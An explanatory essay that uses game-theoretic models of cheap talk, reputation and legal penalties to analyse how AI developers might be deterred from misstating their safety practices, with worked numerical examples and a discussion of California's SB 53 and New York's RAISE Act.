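# Reputation and Legal Liability as Ways to Enforce Truthful Safety Disclosure

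## Why a developer might misstate safety, and two ways to deter it

Companies that build advanced AI models publish safety claims, which are statements about the models' risks, the tests the companies ran, and the precautions they take or promise to take. A company knows far more about whether its claims are true than customers, investors, regulators or the public do, and it can profit from a false claim that people believe. Reputation and legal liability might still keep it honest, because people who discover a false claim may trust the company less and do less business with it, and a court may make it pay. Economists and legal scholars developed theories of both deterrents with other industries in mind, and they disagree about how well either works without the other.

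Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes how it meets its voluntary commitments on its Transparency Hub. In the July 23, 2026 version, it says it protects its models with two-party controls, checks on each user's access and multifactor authentication. The discussion below assumes, purely as a hypothetical, that a security claim like this is false.

The developer would save the expense and delay of the controls while keeping customers who care about them. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand. The misstatement would also reach investors. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that observers expect the company's value to top $1 trillion. At that size, a belief that moved the price by a tenth of one percent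 would be worth a billion dollars. The misstatement would harm customers who chose the developer for its security and, if a thief stole a model and misused it, people who had never dealt with the company.

Outsiders have little means of finding out whether a developer has misstated its safety. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the way developers build, test and safeguard their systems as largely opaque to users, insurers, investors and policymakers. Public documents seldom give the exact conditions of a test, and readers cannot tell from them whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Anthropic states that independent assessors evaluate its security and that it makes their attestations available, which gives outsiders more than the company's word. But developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments. Brundage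 and colleagues propose four levels of audit, of which only the highest could rule out serious deception by the audited company. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible.

AI companies publish little evidence about their security. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on whether material published up to the end of 2024 showed that they had kept their promises to the US government. The companies averaged 53% across all eight commitments but 17% on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Eleven companies, not including Anthropic, scored zero on protecting weights. The researchers counted only what companies chose to publish, and a company may have good security reasons not to describe its defences, so a zero does not show that its weights were unguarded. But outsiders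 cannot tell whether a company that publishes nothing is careful or careless.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing to make it and nobody can check it at the time. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, use the example of a job applicant, Sally, and an employer, Rayco, to show how much such talk can convey. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. Rayco thinks the two are equally likely, and can offer her a demanding job or an undemanding one. If Sally prefers the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie and Rayco can believe her.

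If the demanding job pays better, so that Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and Rayco learns nothing from the claim. In Farrell and Rabin's example, the demanding job is worth 1 to Rayco if Sally is able and 0 if she is not, while the undemanding job is worth 0 if she is able and 3 if she is not. If both cases are equally likely, the demanding job is worth 0.5 to Rayco on average and the undemanding job 1.5, so Rayco gives every applicant the undemanding job. An able Sally then gets 0 instead of the 2 she would have got if Rayco could have believed her.

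A developer wants customers to think its models are well guarded whether or not they are, so a reader who knows this should give an unsupported security claim little weight. This also hurts developers that did install security controls, because they get no credit for them, which gives honest developers their own reason to want false claims penalized.

In the extreme case the result is a babbling equilibrium. *Signaling Games* (2007), an encyclopedia entry, defines this as an equilibrium in which the speaker's message does not depend on what it privately knows and the audience's response does not depend on the message. Neither side gains by changing its behavior alone, because the audience ignores the message and the message carries no information. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course that every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium. No informative equilibrium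 exists when the audience has two possible responses and the speaker always wants the same one.

Interests rarely clash that completely. A developer does not want its models stolen either, and it may not want customers to rely on inadequate defences. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) showed that a better-informed speaker can then still convey something, but only in coarse grades, which become fewer as the wish to exaggerate grows. In a small example from Wolitzky, the truth is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and the speaker wants the audience to believe a figure 3/16 above it. Precise reports fail because a speaker at 0 wants the audience to believe 3/16. Claiming 1/4 misses that by only 1/16, while honesty misses it by 3/16, so the speaker lies. Two broad reports, "lower half" and "upper half", can still work if the audience starts with suitable expectations, because claiming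 "upper half" would then exaggerate more than a speaker at 1/4 wants. If the scale measured security, customers could tell weak developers from strong ones but could learn nothing finer from their reports.

Farrell and Rabin caution that real people lie less, and question each other's statements less, than the theory implies. Babbling is therefore better treated as a worst case than as a forecast.

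### Putting a price on the lie

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one extreme of a continuum. At the other extreme, a speaker can withhold information but cannot falsify it. In between, a speaker can lie but faces a penalty for it, such as loss of reputation or legal liability.

A reputational sanction is the loss a speaker suffers when others revise their view of it and trade with it less, or on worse terms. Iacobucci (2014), in *On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions*, distinguishes this from stigma, where members of a community deliberately punish a wrongdoer. Punishing is a burden on the punisher, so in a large market each person would rather leave it to others. A customer who drops an unreliable supplier, however, can do so purely out of self-interest. The customer has revised its estimate of the supplier's type, a lasting hidden trait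 such as honesty or opportunism.

Anthropic acknowledges in its filing for a stock-market listing that a failure to manage AI safety risks could harm its brand, business and results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Companies going public routinely list their risks at length, so the warning doesn't indicate how large that harm would be.

A legal sanction is a fine, damages award or court order imposed for a false or misleading statement. AI developers could realistically face one. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, alleging among other things that the company misled the public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reported that the state wants court orders, the return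 of money, the surrender of profits and $2,500 per violation. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

One inequality can hold both deterrents. A lie does not pay when

**g ≤ p · δ^T · [ v/(1 − δ) + q · δ^D · F ]**

The symbols have these meanings:

- **g** is the gain from lying: what the developer earns now by making a false claim that people believe.
- **p** is the probability of exposure, the event in which people come to know that the claim was false, and **T** is the number of years before it happens.
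- **δ** is the discount factor: the present worth of one unit received a year from now, between 0 and 1. A company that pays dearly for capital has a lower δ and cares less about later losses.
- **v** is the value of trust: what being believed is worth to the developer each year.
- **q** is the chance that the law punishes an exposed lie, **D** is the further delay in years until it does, and **F** is the size of the penalty.

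The first term in the bracket is lost trust. From exposure onward the developer loses v every year, and the value of those losses at the date of exposure is v + δv + δ²v + … = v/(1 − δ). The second term is the legal sanction, multiplied by its probability and discounted for the further delay. Both terms are valued at the date of exposure, so multiplying by δ^T converts them to their value on the day of the lie. Multiplying by p accounts for the possibility that the lie is never exposed.

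Iacobucci uses a condition of the same form for a firm deciding whether to obey a law. The firm complies if doing so costs no more than the expected fine plus the future profit it would lose by not complying. In his basic model, however, the probability multiplies only the fine, because he assumes that trading partners always see the misconduct, even when nobody can prove it in court. That assumption fits a buyer who has the faulty goods in hand but not a statement about access controls inside a company, so here p also multiplies the lost trust.

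Reputation alone can deter a lie. Suppose g = 10, v = 3 and δ = 0.9, with no legal penalty. The loss of trust is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 at the date of exposure. If exposure is certain and comes after one year, that loss is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27 on the day of the lie. This is well above the gain of 10, so the developer does better by telling the truth. With a 50% chance of exposure, the expected loss is 13.5, which still exceeds the gain. Lying becomes worthwhile only if the chance drops below about 37%.

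Legal liability adds to the deterrent. If an exposed lie has an even chance of bringing a penalty of 20 two years after exposure, that prospect is worth 0.5 × 0.81 × 20 = 8.1 at the date of exposure. On the day of the lie, with a 50% chance of exposure a year later, it is worth only about 3.6, which raises the total deterrent from 13.5 to about 17.1. If the chance of exposure is 25% instead, the total falls to about 8.6 and the developer still gains by lying. Halving p halves both sanctions because p · δ^T multiplies both. A legal penalty that arrives only after exposure therefore shares reputation's main weakness, since both depend on the truth coming out soon enough to matter. Law avoids this weakness only where it makes exposure likelier or earlier, for instance through compulsory audits.

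The inequality covers only a single lie, but a developer that repeats a false claim can collect g again each year until someone exposes it. The inequality also assumes that exposure destroys trust completely and permanently. If customers came back after three years, guaranteed exposure would cost only about 7.3 in the easy case, and the lie would be profitable.

In practice, v isn't fixed either. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (Boston 25 News) reports that Anthropic's filing warned that a serious incident with any company's most advanced AI could damage the whole industry's reputation. A developer that expects a rival's accident to ruin its reputation anyway has less to protect by being truthful. Also, v measures what trust is worth to the developer, which may be unrelated to the harm a false claim could do to other people.

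Under the formula, more severe punishment can also make up for a lower probability of punishment. If p is halved and v and F are doubled, the right-hand side stays the same. Fluet and Mungan (2022), in *Reputational versus Beckerian Sanctions*, give a reason to doubt this trade-off. A lower probability of punishment makes verdicts less informative about the people who receive them, which reduces the reputational loss from a verdict. In their model, offenders respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity.

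Scholars take three broad positions on how reputation and legal liability fit together. Some hold that reputation can suffice. Iacobucci cites economists who think legal penalties may be inappropriate in some settings because the informal losses are already so large. Others hold that liability is needed. Baker and Choi (2018), in *Reputation and Litigation*, find both sanctions costly but give the legal one an advantage. Higher damages bring more lawsuits and also raise the recovery in existing ones, an effect that a harsher reputational sanction lacks. A third group holds that each sanction depends on the other. Shapira, in *Law and Reputation*, rejects the assumption that market forces would work just as well without the threat of litigation.

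## The case for reputation: loss of future trust as the penalty for lying

A company that expects to make many claims may keep them all true without any threat from a court, as long as it values being believed later more than the gain from one false claim now.

*Persuasion for the Long-Run* (Best and Quigley, 2016) gives the example of a construction firm that proposes one project to each of a series of mayors. A third of the firm's projects are good for the city, and only the firm knows which ones. A mayor gains 1 by approving a good project and loses 1 by approving a bad one, while the firm gains 1 from any approval. If there were just one project, the mayor would ignore the firm's report, as Rayco ignored Sally's claim, and reject the project because it is more likely to be bad than good.

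With a long series of projects, each mayor can look up the firm's past reports and see how the projects turned out. Suppose mayors follow the firm's reports until one proves false, and from then on ignore everything the firm says. An honest firm wins approval for a third of its projects, so trust is worth 1/3 per project to it on average. A lie about a bad project earns 1 at once but costs the firm every later approval. Honesty pays if

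**δ/(3(1 − δ)) > 1**

which holds when δ is above 0.75. This is the inequality for a lie that does not pay, with g = 1, v = 1/3, certain exposure one period later and no legal penalty. The threat is credible because babbling is always an equilibrium.

Here δ covers the gap between one project and the next, which need not be a year. If a firm values a unit received next year at 0.9 and has a project every two years, its δ is 0.81 and it stays honest. If it has a project only every three years, its δ is about 0.73 and it lies. Reputation therefore has the most force over companies that need people to believe them often, such as a developer that launches several models a year and has to keep renewing contracts.

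### Why the audience might forgive

Ignoring a speaker for good also hurts the audience, which loses a source of information. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, compare this threat to that of a parent who tells a child that nobody believes a liar but doesn't really want to stop listening.

In their main example, a salesperson deals repeatedly with the same customer. Suppose two in three goods are low quality. The salesperson earns 1 from every sale. The customer gets 1 for a right decision (buying a good item or refusing a bad one) and 0 for a wrong one. If the salesperson tells the truth and the customer believes it, the salesperson averages 1/3 per round and the customer averages 1. If the customer stops listening and never buys, those averages fall to 0 and 2/3. After a lie, both would therefore gain by agreeing to forget it and start again, and a salesperson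 who expects that agreement has little to fear from lying.

Kivinen and Kuzmics look for arrangements that would survive such a conversation. The two parties must never reach a point where both would strictly prefer what the same arrangement prescribes at some other point. Game theorists call this requirement weak renegotiation-proofness. It implies that the customer must be at least as well off while punishing the salesperson as in ordinary dealings, or the customer would agree to call off the punishment.

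The main theorem is that no arrangement of this kind gives the audience, here the customer, its best possible result or one very close to it. If ordinary dealings gave the customer the best result, the punishment would have to give it too. The customer gets that result only when the salesperson tells the truth and the customer acts on it. A salesperson can profit by lying to a customer this trusting, so the arrangement would not punish the salesperson.

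In one compromise that can survive, the salesperson always tells the truth, and the customer acts on the report 70% of the time and buys regardless 30% of the time. The customer averages 0.8 per round and the salesperson about 0.53. After a lie, the customer acts on the report only 40% of the time and otherwise refuses to buy. If the salesperson is truthful during this punishment, the customer still averages 0.8 and has no reason to end it early. The salesperson can make at most 0.4 per round during the punishment, even by lying. When two in three goods are bad, the efficient arrangements give the customer between 2/3 and 5/6. In effect, the customer rewards honesty by sometimes buying goods it would rather refuse.

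This objection is strongest for a single large customer with a long relationship to one supplier. Thousands of separate customers would find it hard to negotiate a joint agreement to forgive a lie. Kivinen and Kuzmics also assume that everyone already knows the speaker's motives, so a lie reveals nothing lasting about the speaker. If a lie instead shows customers that a company is opportunistic, they leave out of self-interest, and there is no punishment for them to call off.

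### A good record can be built in order to be spent

Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models an advisor who is either a friend, who wants what the audience wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The advisor's type never changes, and the audience doesn't know which type he is. The audience makes a series of decisions, some more important than others, and learns after each one whether the advice was true. A friend tells the truth, while an enemy has to choose when to lie because his first lie reveals that he is an enemy.

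An example with two decisions shows how the enemy chooses. Suppose 80% of advisors are friends, and each decision has two possible answers that are equally likely to be right. The decisions have importance x1 and x2, which everyone knows in advance. On a decision of importance x, the enemy wins x if the audience errs and loses x if it is right. If the audience ignores him and guesses, he gets 0 on average. He doesn't discount the future.

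At the second decision the enemy has no reputation left to protect, so he lies. The audience follows any advisor with a clean record, because at least 80% of such advisors are friends. At the first decision the enemy therefore compares two plans:

- **Lie at once.** He wins x1, the audience then knows him for an enemy and ignores him, and his total is x1.
- **Tell the truth, then lie.** He loses x1, keeps the audience's trust and wins x2, so his total is x2 − x1.

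The enemy has reason to tell the truth first only if x2 − x1 ≥ x1, or x2 ≥ 2·x1, where x1 and x2 are the values of the first and second decisions. If the decisions are worth 1 and 3, he gets 1 by lying at once and 2 by waiting until the second decision to lie. If they are worth 1 and 1.5, he would get only 0.5 by waiting, so he lies at once.

When the second decision is important enough, concern for reputation makes the first report true. But every enemy then tells the truth at first, so a clean record doesn't help the audience tell friends from enemies, and accuracy on small matters can be poor evidence of honesty on a large one. When the more important decision comes, the audience still believes there is an 80% chance that the advisor is a friend, and one advisor in five deceives it.

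A clean record means more when the audience starts out suspicious. Suppose only 40% of advisors are friends, the first decision is worth 1, and the second is worth 3. If every enemy told the truth at first, the audience would still think the advisor was more likely an enemy than a friend and would ignore the second piece of advice. Enemies would then gain nothing from passing up the chance to lie at the first decision. In equilibrium, a third of enemies lie at the first decision, so a clean record raises the audience's confidence that the advisor is a friend from 40% to 50%. The audience then follows the second piece of advice two times in three, just often enough to make enemies indifferent between lying at the first decision and waiting.

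Safety claims could follow the same pattern if each generation of AI models is worth much more than the last. A developer could then report accurately on its early models and still plan to misreport a later one.

A company selling AI models is seldom an enemy in Sobel's sense, because it does not usually want its customers to fail. Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque (1992) also studied advisors whose interests oppose the audience's, but *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) considers a speaker who wants the audience to act the same way whatever the truth, as a seller wants every customer to buy. The speaker either acts strategically or follows a fixed rule of always reporting good news truthfully and lying about bad news a set fraction of the time. Its reputation is the probability the audience assigns to its following the rule.

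Under these assumptions, one lie does not destroy a speaker's credibility. Suppose the news is good a third of the time and the rule is to lie about a quarter of bad news. The audience will act on a good report as long as it expects the speaker to lie in fewer than half of bad cases. If it is 90% confident that the speaker follows the rule, a strategic speaker could lie about all bad news and still be credible, because the audience would expect lies in only 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 32.5% of bad cases. If the audience discovered a lie, its confidence would fall from 90% to about 69%, since a rule-follower might have told the same lie.

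Mathevet and colleagues work out the equilibrium that is best for the speaker. When its reputation is very high, the speaker always lies about bad news, and the audience still believes it. The speaker would benefit so little from more trust that it gains more by exploiting the trust it already has. At lower reputations it mixes truth and lies and, with rare exceptions in their computations, tells the truth less often the better its reputation is. They mention Toyota's safety recalls and Volkswagen's emissions scandal as anecdotal evidence that firms relax their standards when they are most popular.

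They also cite a theorem by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) implying that the speaker eventually loses its reputation for trustworthiness, but this takes so long that it hardly affects what a very patient speaker earns. If the fixed rule is close to the speaker's ideal, such a speaker earns almost as much as if it could legally bind itself to that ideal. But that ideal includes as many lies as the audience will tolerate, which leaves the audience no better off than if it had ignored the reports. A company can therefore care a great deal about its reputation without reporting truthfully.

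### Speakers who dislike lying

Reputation can work even if no speaker follows a fixed rule. In Pei (2020), *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, every speaker would lie to an audience that believed it, but some dislike lying more than others. The model measures this dislike as a lying cost between 0 and 1, where 1 is the benefit of getting the audience to act. Each speaker knows its own lying cost, but the audience knows only the range of possible costs and the speaker's record.

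Suppose again that the news is good a third of the time. If the audience knows exactly how much a speaker dislikes lying, the speaker can average at most 1/3, which it can get by always telling the truth. A patient speaker with no dislike of lying can do better if the audience thinks its dislike might be as high as 0.5. Pei's formula then allows it to average up to about 0.53. As the strongest dislike the audience considers possible approaches 1, this limit rises to 2/3, which is what the speaker could average by binding itself to its ideal rule.

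A speaker can gain by lying repeatedly and rebuilding its reputation afterward. In the equilibria that Pei constructs, every kind of speaker lies some of the time while the audience is still learning, but the kind that most dislikes lying tells the truth most often. Because even that kind lies occasionally, a single lie doesn't prove that a speaker is one of the others, and the others can rebuild their reputations by telling the truth for a while.

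Pei then allows for speakers who would lose more by lying than they could ever gain. Their possible presence can make unscrupulous speakers worse off. If the audience thinks the speaker might have very strong scruples, a speaker with milder scruples can do well by imitating the strictest behavior, and so is willing to lie less often. Unscrupulous speakers then have fewer chances to lie without standing out.

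### A reputation for keeping promises

Many safety claims are promises about what a developer will do. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020), in *A Reputation for Honesty*, model a firm that makes promises about its own actions. In each period, the firm privately learns whether high quality is cheap or expensive to supply. It then announces a quality level, and a customer decides whether to trust it. An honest firm announces whatever level suits it but always keeps its word, while an opportunistic firm can break its word. Later customers see whether the firm's past actions matched its announcements.

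A reputation for keeping its word can be more useful to a firm than one for always doing the same thing. Suppose high quality is cheap to supply three-quarters of the time. In each period, a firm that customers trust earns 1 if it supplies high quality cheaply and loses 1 if it supplies high quality when that is expensive. If customers would leave after a single low-quality period, the firm may supply high quality throughout and average 0.5. If customers trust it to keep its word, it can announce low quality in the expensive periods, make no sales then, and average 0.75. Similarly, a developer known for keeping its word could admit that one release had weaker safeguards than the last without losing people's trust in its other statements.

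But keeping one's word doesn't guarantee this reward. Suppose customers suspect that any firm promising high quality is an opportunist. Honest and opportunistic firms then both announce low quality and supply it, customers stay away, and the firms earn nothing. Every firm has kept its word, but customers never find out whether their suspicion is right because no firm promises high quality.

Fudenberg and colleagues show that this outcome can't occur if there is a little uncertainty about what the firm is able to do, with each action occasionally being the only one open to it. For example, a contractor is sometimes too ill to do good work, and a firm facing an occasional regulatory inspection would risk fines and closure if it did poor work. An honest firm then has to announce high quality from time to time, so customers can't treat the announcement as a sure sign of dishonesty. Whenever they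 doubt an announcement and the firm follows through, their estimate of its honesty rises noticeably, so their doubts can last only a limited number of periods.

The bound on that number grows with the logarithm of the customers' initial doubt. If they initially give the firm a 1% chance of being honest, the bound is about twice as large as if they give it 10%. A sufficiently patient firm can bear these losses and still earn close to its ideal profit in every equilibrium. In the example, suppose that high quality is cheap half the time, and that the firm can supply only high quality in 1% of periods and only low quality in another 1%. A patient firm is then guaranteed a profit of at least 0.46, compared with an ideal of 0.50.

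The result holds only if customers get some reliable sign of whether the firm kept each promise, and they seldom do when the promise concerns security inside an AI company. The inspection example also relies on a regulator, so reputation sometimes needs help from the law to produce this result.

### When the evidence is noisy

Whether a company has an accident doesn't prove whether it lied about its precautions, a problem economists call imperfect monitoring. In *Persuasion for the Long Run*, Best and Quigley (2017) worked out the losses this causes, using the example of an online seller whose customers leave reviews.

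A third of the seller's goods are of high quality, each sale earns the seller 1, and a review is accurate with probability r. Customers punish a bad review by ignoring the seller for a while. To deter lies about low-quality goods, the punishment must cost the seller 1/r, because a lie leads to a bad review only with probability r and earns 1. But an honest seller of a high-quality item also gets a bad review with probability 1 − r, and customers can't tell that the review is wrong. Its average profit per period, outside periods of punishment and after allowing for the expected cost of them, is

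**(1/3) · [1 − (1 − r)/r] = (2r − 1)/(3r)**

The harshest punishment available is to ignore the seller permanently. Comparing the resulting loss with the required 1/r gives the smallest δ at which honesty can last, which solves δ/(1 − δ) = 3/(2r − 1).

| Accuracy of reviews (r) | Punishment needed (1/r) | Average profit of an honest seller | Smallest δ for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
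| 90% | 1.11 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| 75% | 1.33 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| 60% | 1.67 | 0.11 | 0.94 |

An honest seller loses a third of its profit to undeserved punishment when reviews are 75% accurate. Customers are also worse off, because they ignore true reports while the punishment lasts. When reviews are only 60% accurate, only a very patient seller stays honest.

Best and Quigley show that customers can't prevent undeserved punishments by reading many reviews and averaging out the errors if each customer sees the whole record. A seller with an excellent run of reviews could lie and lose little, so customers who saw that run would stop believing the seller. They believe the seller only if the very next bad review would hurt it enough to deter lying, so sellers are still sometimes punished when they don't deserve it.

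A coarse rating can do better. In Best and Quigley's scheme, a website gives the seller a good rating for a long run of sales and then counts the bad reviews. If there are too many, it switches the rating to bad for a fixed time, and customers ignore the seller. Otherwise the good rating continues. Over a long run, an honest seller almost never fails this test by bad luck. Customers see only the current rating and don't know when the next count is due, so they can't identify the moments when the seller could safely lie. The seller does lie at some of those moments, but they are a very small share of its sales. The abstract of the published article, *Persuasion for the long run*, states the general result that coarse summaries can support, without loss, any pattern of communication that the speaker prefers to one-off cheap talk.

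A speaker can still lie as often as its audience will tolerate, so a rating that summarizes its record can make the speaker more credible without making it fully honest. Whoever designs the rating has to set the standard for honesty.

Stockbrokers provide some evidence that summaries matter. In 2002 the US National Association of Securities Dealers, the industry's self-regulatory body, required brokerages to disclose the overall distribution of their recommendations. Best and Quigley cite research showing that "buy" recommendations fell from 60% to 42% of the total when the rule came in, and that share prices began to respond more strongly to them. Both changes are consistent with brokers becoming more selective and investors noticing. However, other reforms of brokers' research followed the collapse of technology shares at about the same time, so the rule may not explain all of the change.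 Brokers' concern for their reputations had also not been enough to make them publish the summaries before the rule required it.

An audience can sometimes discipline a speaker without ever learning whether a particular report was true. In Renault, Solan and Vieille (2012), *Dynamic Sender-Receiver Games*, an advisor reports on a long series of cases, and the audience knows how often each answer should come up. In one example, two answers are equally likely, and the advisor always wants the audience to act on the same one. Once the advisor has used up its quota of that answer, the audience stops listening for the rest of the block of cases, so the advisor can choose only which cases get the favored answer. Because it values the favored action more when that action is right, it does best to tell the truth most of the time.

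The method suits a referee who assesses hundreds of applicants better than a developer that reports on a few models a year. Nobody knows what share of new AI models should be dangerous, and the share may change from one generation to the next. An audience can still give less weight to a developer's reports if they describe every model as low-risk.

### The argument against adding liability

A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made the best-known policy argument for this position in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010). They concluded that for many widely sold products, the right to sue manufacturers over injuries may not be worth what it costs.

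Polinsky and Shavell weighed three possible benefits of product liability against its legal costs. The first is safer products, but manufacturers already have a reason to avoid injuring customers, because their sales may fall when people learn of the injuries. Safety regulation often adds to that pressure. They found little evidence in studies of private aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine that liability had made these products safer. The second benefit is that liability discourages people from buying dangerous products by raising their prices. But prices also rise to cover legal costs, which discourages people from buying products that are worth having. The third is compensation for victims, but many already have insurance that covers some or all of their losses. Polinsky and Shavell estimated that the legal system costs roughly a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim.

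On this argument, liability for false safety claims is worth paying for only where lost trust would not deter the lie. In the earlier example, where a lie was certain to be exposed after a year, the developer stood to gain 10 from lying and to lose trust worth 27. A fine would not change its decision, although the threat of lawsuits could still cost it and its customers money. If exposure were much less likely, a fine could deter a lie that lost trust alone would not.

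Polinsky and Shavell's argument relies on buyers learning of a danger in time to change what they buy. They were writing about injuries, which customers often notice, and they did not claim that markets discipline every manufacturer. A false statement about precautions, however, may injure nobody for years. Shapira also replies that much of what buyers learn about corporate misconduct comes from lawsuits.

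## The case for legal liability: penalties set by courts

A company that lies can lose only as much trust as it has, however much it gained from the lie. Lawmakers and courts can instead set penalties large enough to cancel the gain from lying, even though some lies are never discovered. They can also penalize a company that no longer needs anyone's trust.

### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a developer has no reputation to lose, so that v is 0 in the inequality given earlier. Leaving delay aside, a lie doesn't pay when g ≤ p · q · F. The smallest penalty that removes the gain is therefore

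**F = g / (p · q)**

If half of all lies come to light and courts punish half of those, they punish one lie in four. To offset the expected gain, the penalty has to be four times what the lie earns, or 40 for a lie that earns 10. Making the developer hand back its profit would not be enough, because the developer would still keep the 10 three times out of four and earn 7.5 per lie on average. Gary Becker's 1968 article *Crime and Punishment* brought this reasoning into modern economics.

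Delay raises the required penalty. If exposure takes a year, punishment takes two more, and the yearly discount factor δ is 0.9, a penalty of 40 is worth about 29 on the day of the lie. To be worth 40 that day, the penalty has to be about 55.

Where the developer also has trust to lose, the court only needs to make up the shortfall:

**F = [ g / (p · δ^T) − v/(1 − δ) ] / (q · δ^D)**

In the earlier example where the lie had a 25% chance of being exposed and a penalty of 20 was too small to deter it, a penalty of about 36 would have been enough. If the developer had no trust to lose, the penalty would have to be about 110.

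A court may find it easier to measure the harm a lie did than the profit it brought. It could then set the penalty at h/(p · q), where h is the harm, so that on average liars pay for all the harm they do. Whether the penalty is based on harm or profit matters little for deliberate lies, provided that it exceeds g/(p · q), but it matters more for careless statements. Suppose an unchecked claim has a 10% chance of being false and would do 100 of harm if it were. Checking it is worth up to 10. A developer that expects to pay for the full harm will make a check that costs 4 and skip one that costs 15. If it expected to pay several times the harm, it would make both checks or withhold the claim.

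### What a court can do that customers cannot

Reputation cannot stop the enemy in Joel Sobel's model from lying at his last decision, but a court penalty can. If that decision is worth 3, he gains 6 by lying, since he wins 3 instead of losing 3. If a court punished half of such lies, any penalty above 12 would deter him. A developer is in a similar position if it is about to sell itself, or if it expects one model to be worth more than everything it sells later.

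Courts can also obtain evidence that customers never see. A party to a US civil suit can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. If the developer had lied about its access controls, the access logs and the engineers' messages would probably show it. But a plaintiff needs some grounds for suspicion before a judge will let the case go ahead. In federal securities suits, investors usually get no documents until the judge has ruled that their complaint is strong enough.

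California's main law on advanced AI gives state officials other ways to detect false disclosures. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text in an online archive of AI laws, shows that developers may black out parts of their published safety documents but must keep the full versions for five years. The largest developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI models, and the public cannot request these summaries. The law forbids developers from punishing safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to the Attorney General. These provisions can raise p and q, the chances of exposure and punishment, and so strengthen deterrence without a larger penalty.

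A court can order a dishonest supplier to compensate people it has already harmed. Those people get nothing when customers stop buying from the supplier. Courts can order compensation only where the law gives victims a claim, and fines normally go to the state.

### Why damages can cost less than lost trade

Baker and Choi compare legal and reputational sanctions in a model of a firm that sells a good to a series of customers. The firm's effort affects the quality of the good, but customers can't observe that effort, so the firm wouldn't make it without some penalty for poor quality. The penalty can be damages that the firm promises to pay, as in a warranty, the loss of customers who take their business elsewhere, or both.

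Public Citizen's *Paper on Formal and Informal Sanctions in Consumer Protection* reproduces the abstract of a related paper by the same two scholars, which identifies a drawback of each sanction: lawsuits use up resources, and reputational punishment prevents trades that would have benefited both sides. If a careful firm sometimes makes a bad item by chance, these losses occur even when the firm has done nothing wrong.

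A numerical example illustrates why Baker and Choi give the legal sanction an advantage. Suppose effort costs the firm 4 per item and cuts the chance of a bad item from 50% to 10%. The firm will make the effort if each bad item costs it at least 10 on average, because the 40-point drop then saves it at least 4 per item.

Suppose the firm pays damages of 12 to anyone who sues over a bad item. Suing is more trouble for some customers than for others, and six out of ten think it worthwhile. The firm then pays 72 for every ten bad items, or 7.2 each, which is too little to justify the effort. If damages rise to 15, seven out of ten sue, and the firm pays 105, or 10.5 each, which gives it reason to make the effort.

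The firm now pays 33 more. Of this, 15 goes to the seventh customer, whose suit takes additional time and money. Baker and Choi call this the marginal effect of higher damages. The other 18 goes to the six customers who would have sued anyway and now receive 3 more each, which is the inframarginal effect. That 18 deters the firm as much as any other payment, but it only moves money from the firm to its customers. Customers who expect larger damages will also pay more for the product.

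Reputational punishment has no equivalent of that 18. If the firm makes a profit of 3 on each sale, customers have to refuse eleven more purchases to cost it another 33. Nobody receives the lost profit, and the customers go without goods they wanted. The seventh lawsuit costs the customer at most 15, or she would not have sued. The lawsuit is therefore cheaper as long as it adds less than 18 to the firm's own legal bills.

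That condition may fail in practice, because both sides tend to spend more on a lawsuit when more money is at stake. The example also assumes that customers know when they have received a bad item. Someone who relied on a false claim about access controls may never find out it was false, and so would not sue however high the damages were.

### What the law penalizes

SB 53 forbids anyone who has trained an AI model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. The law would therefore usually not cover a false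 claim about how often a chatbot gives bad medical advice.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that describes how they handle catastrophic risk, including how they protect unreleased model weights. They must follow it, and they may not make materially false statements about whether they do. The state can therefore penalize a developer for breaking a promise in its framework, even if the promise was sincere. A developer can lawfully weaken the promise if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

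The ban does not apply to statements that a developer made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to developers above the revenue threshold. A smaller company that trained such a model is still banned from making false statements about catastrophic risk but does not face this penalty. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments to the bill added the good-faith exception and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million.

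The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same ban and the same exception. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the act creates no right for private citizens to sue. The maximums were originally $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes.

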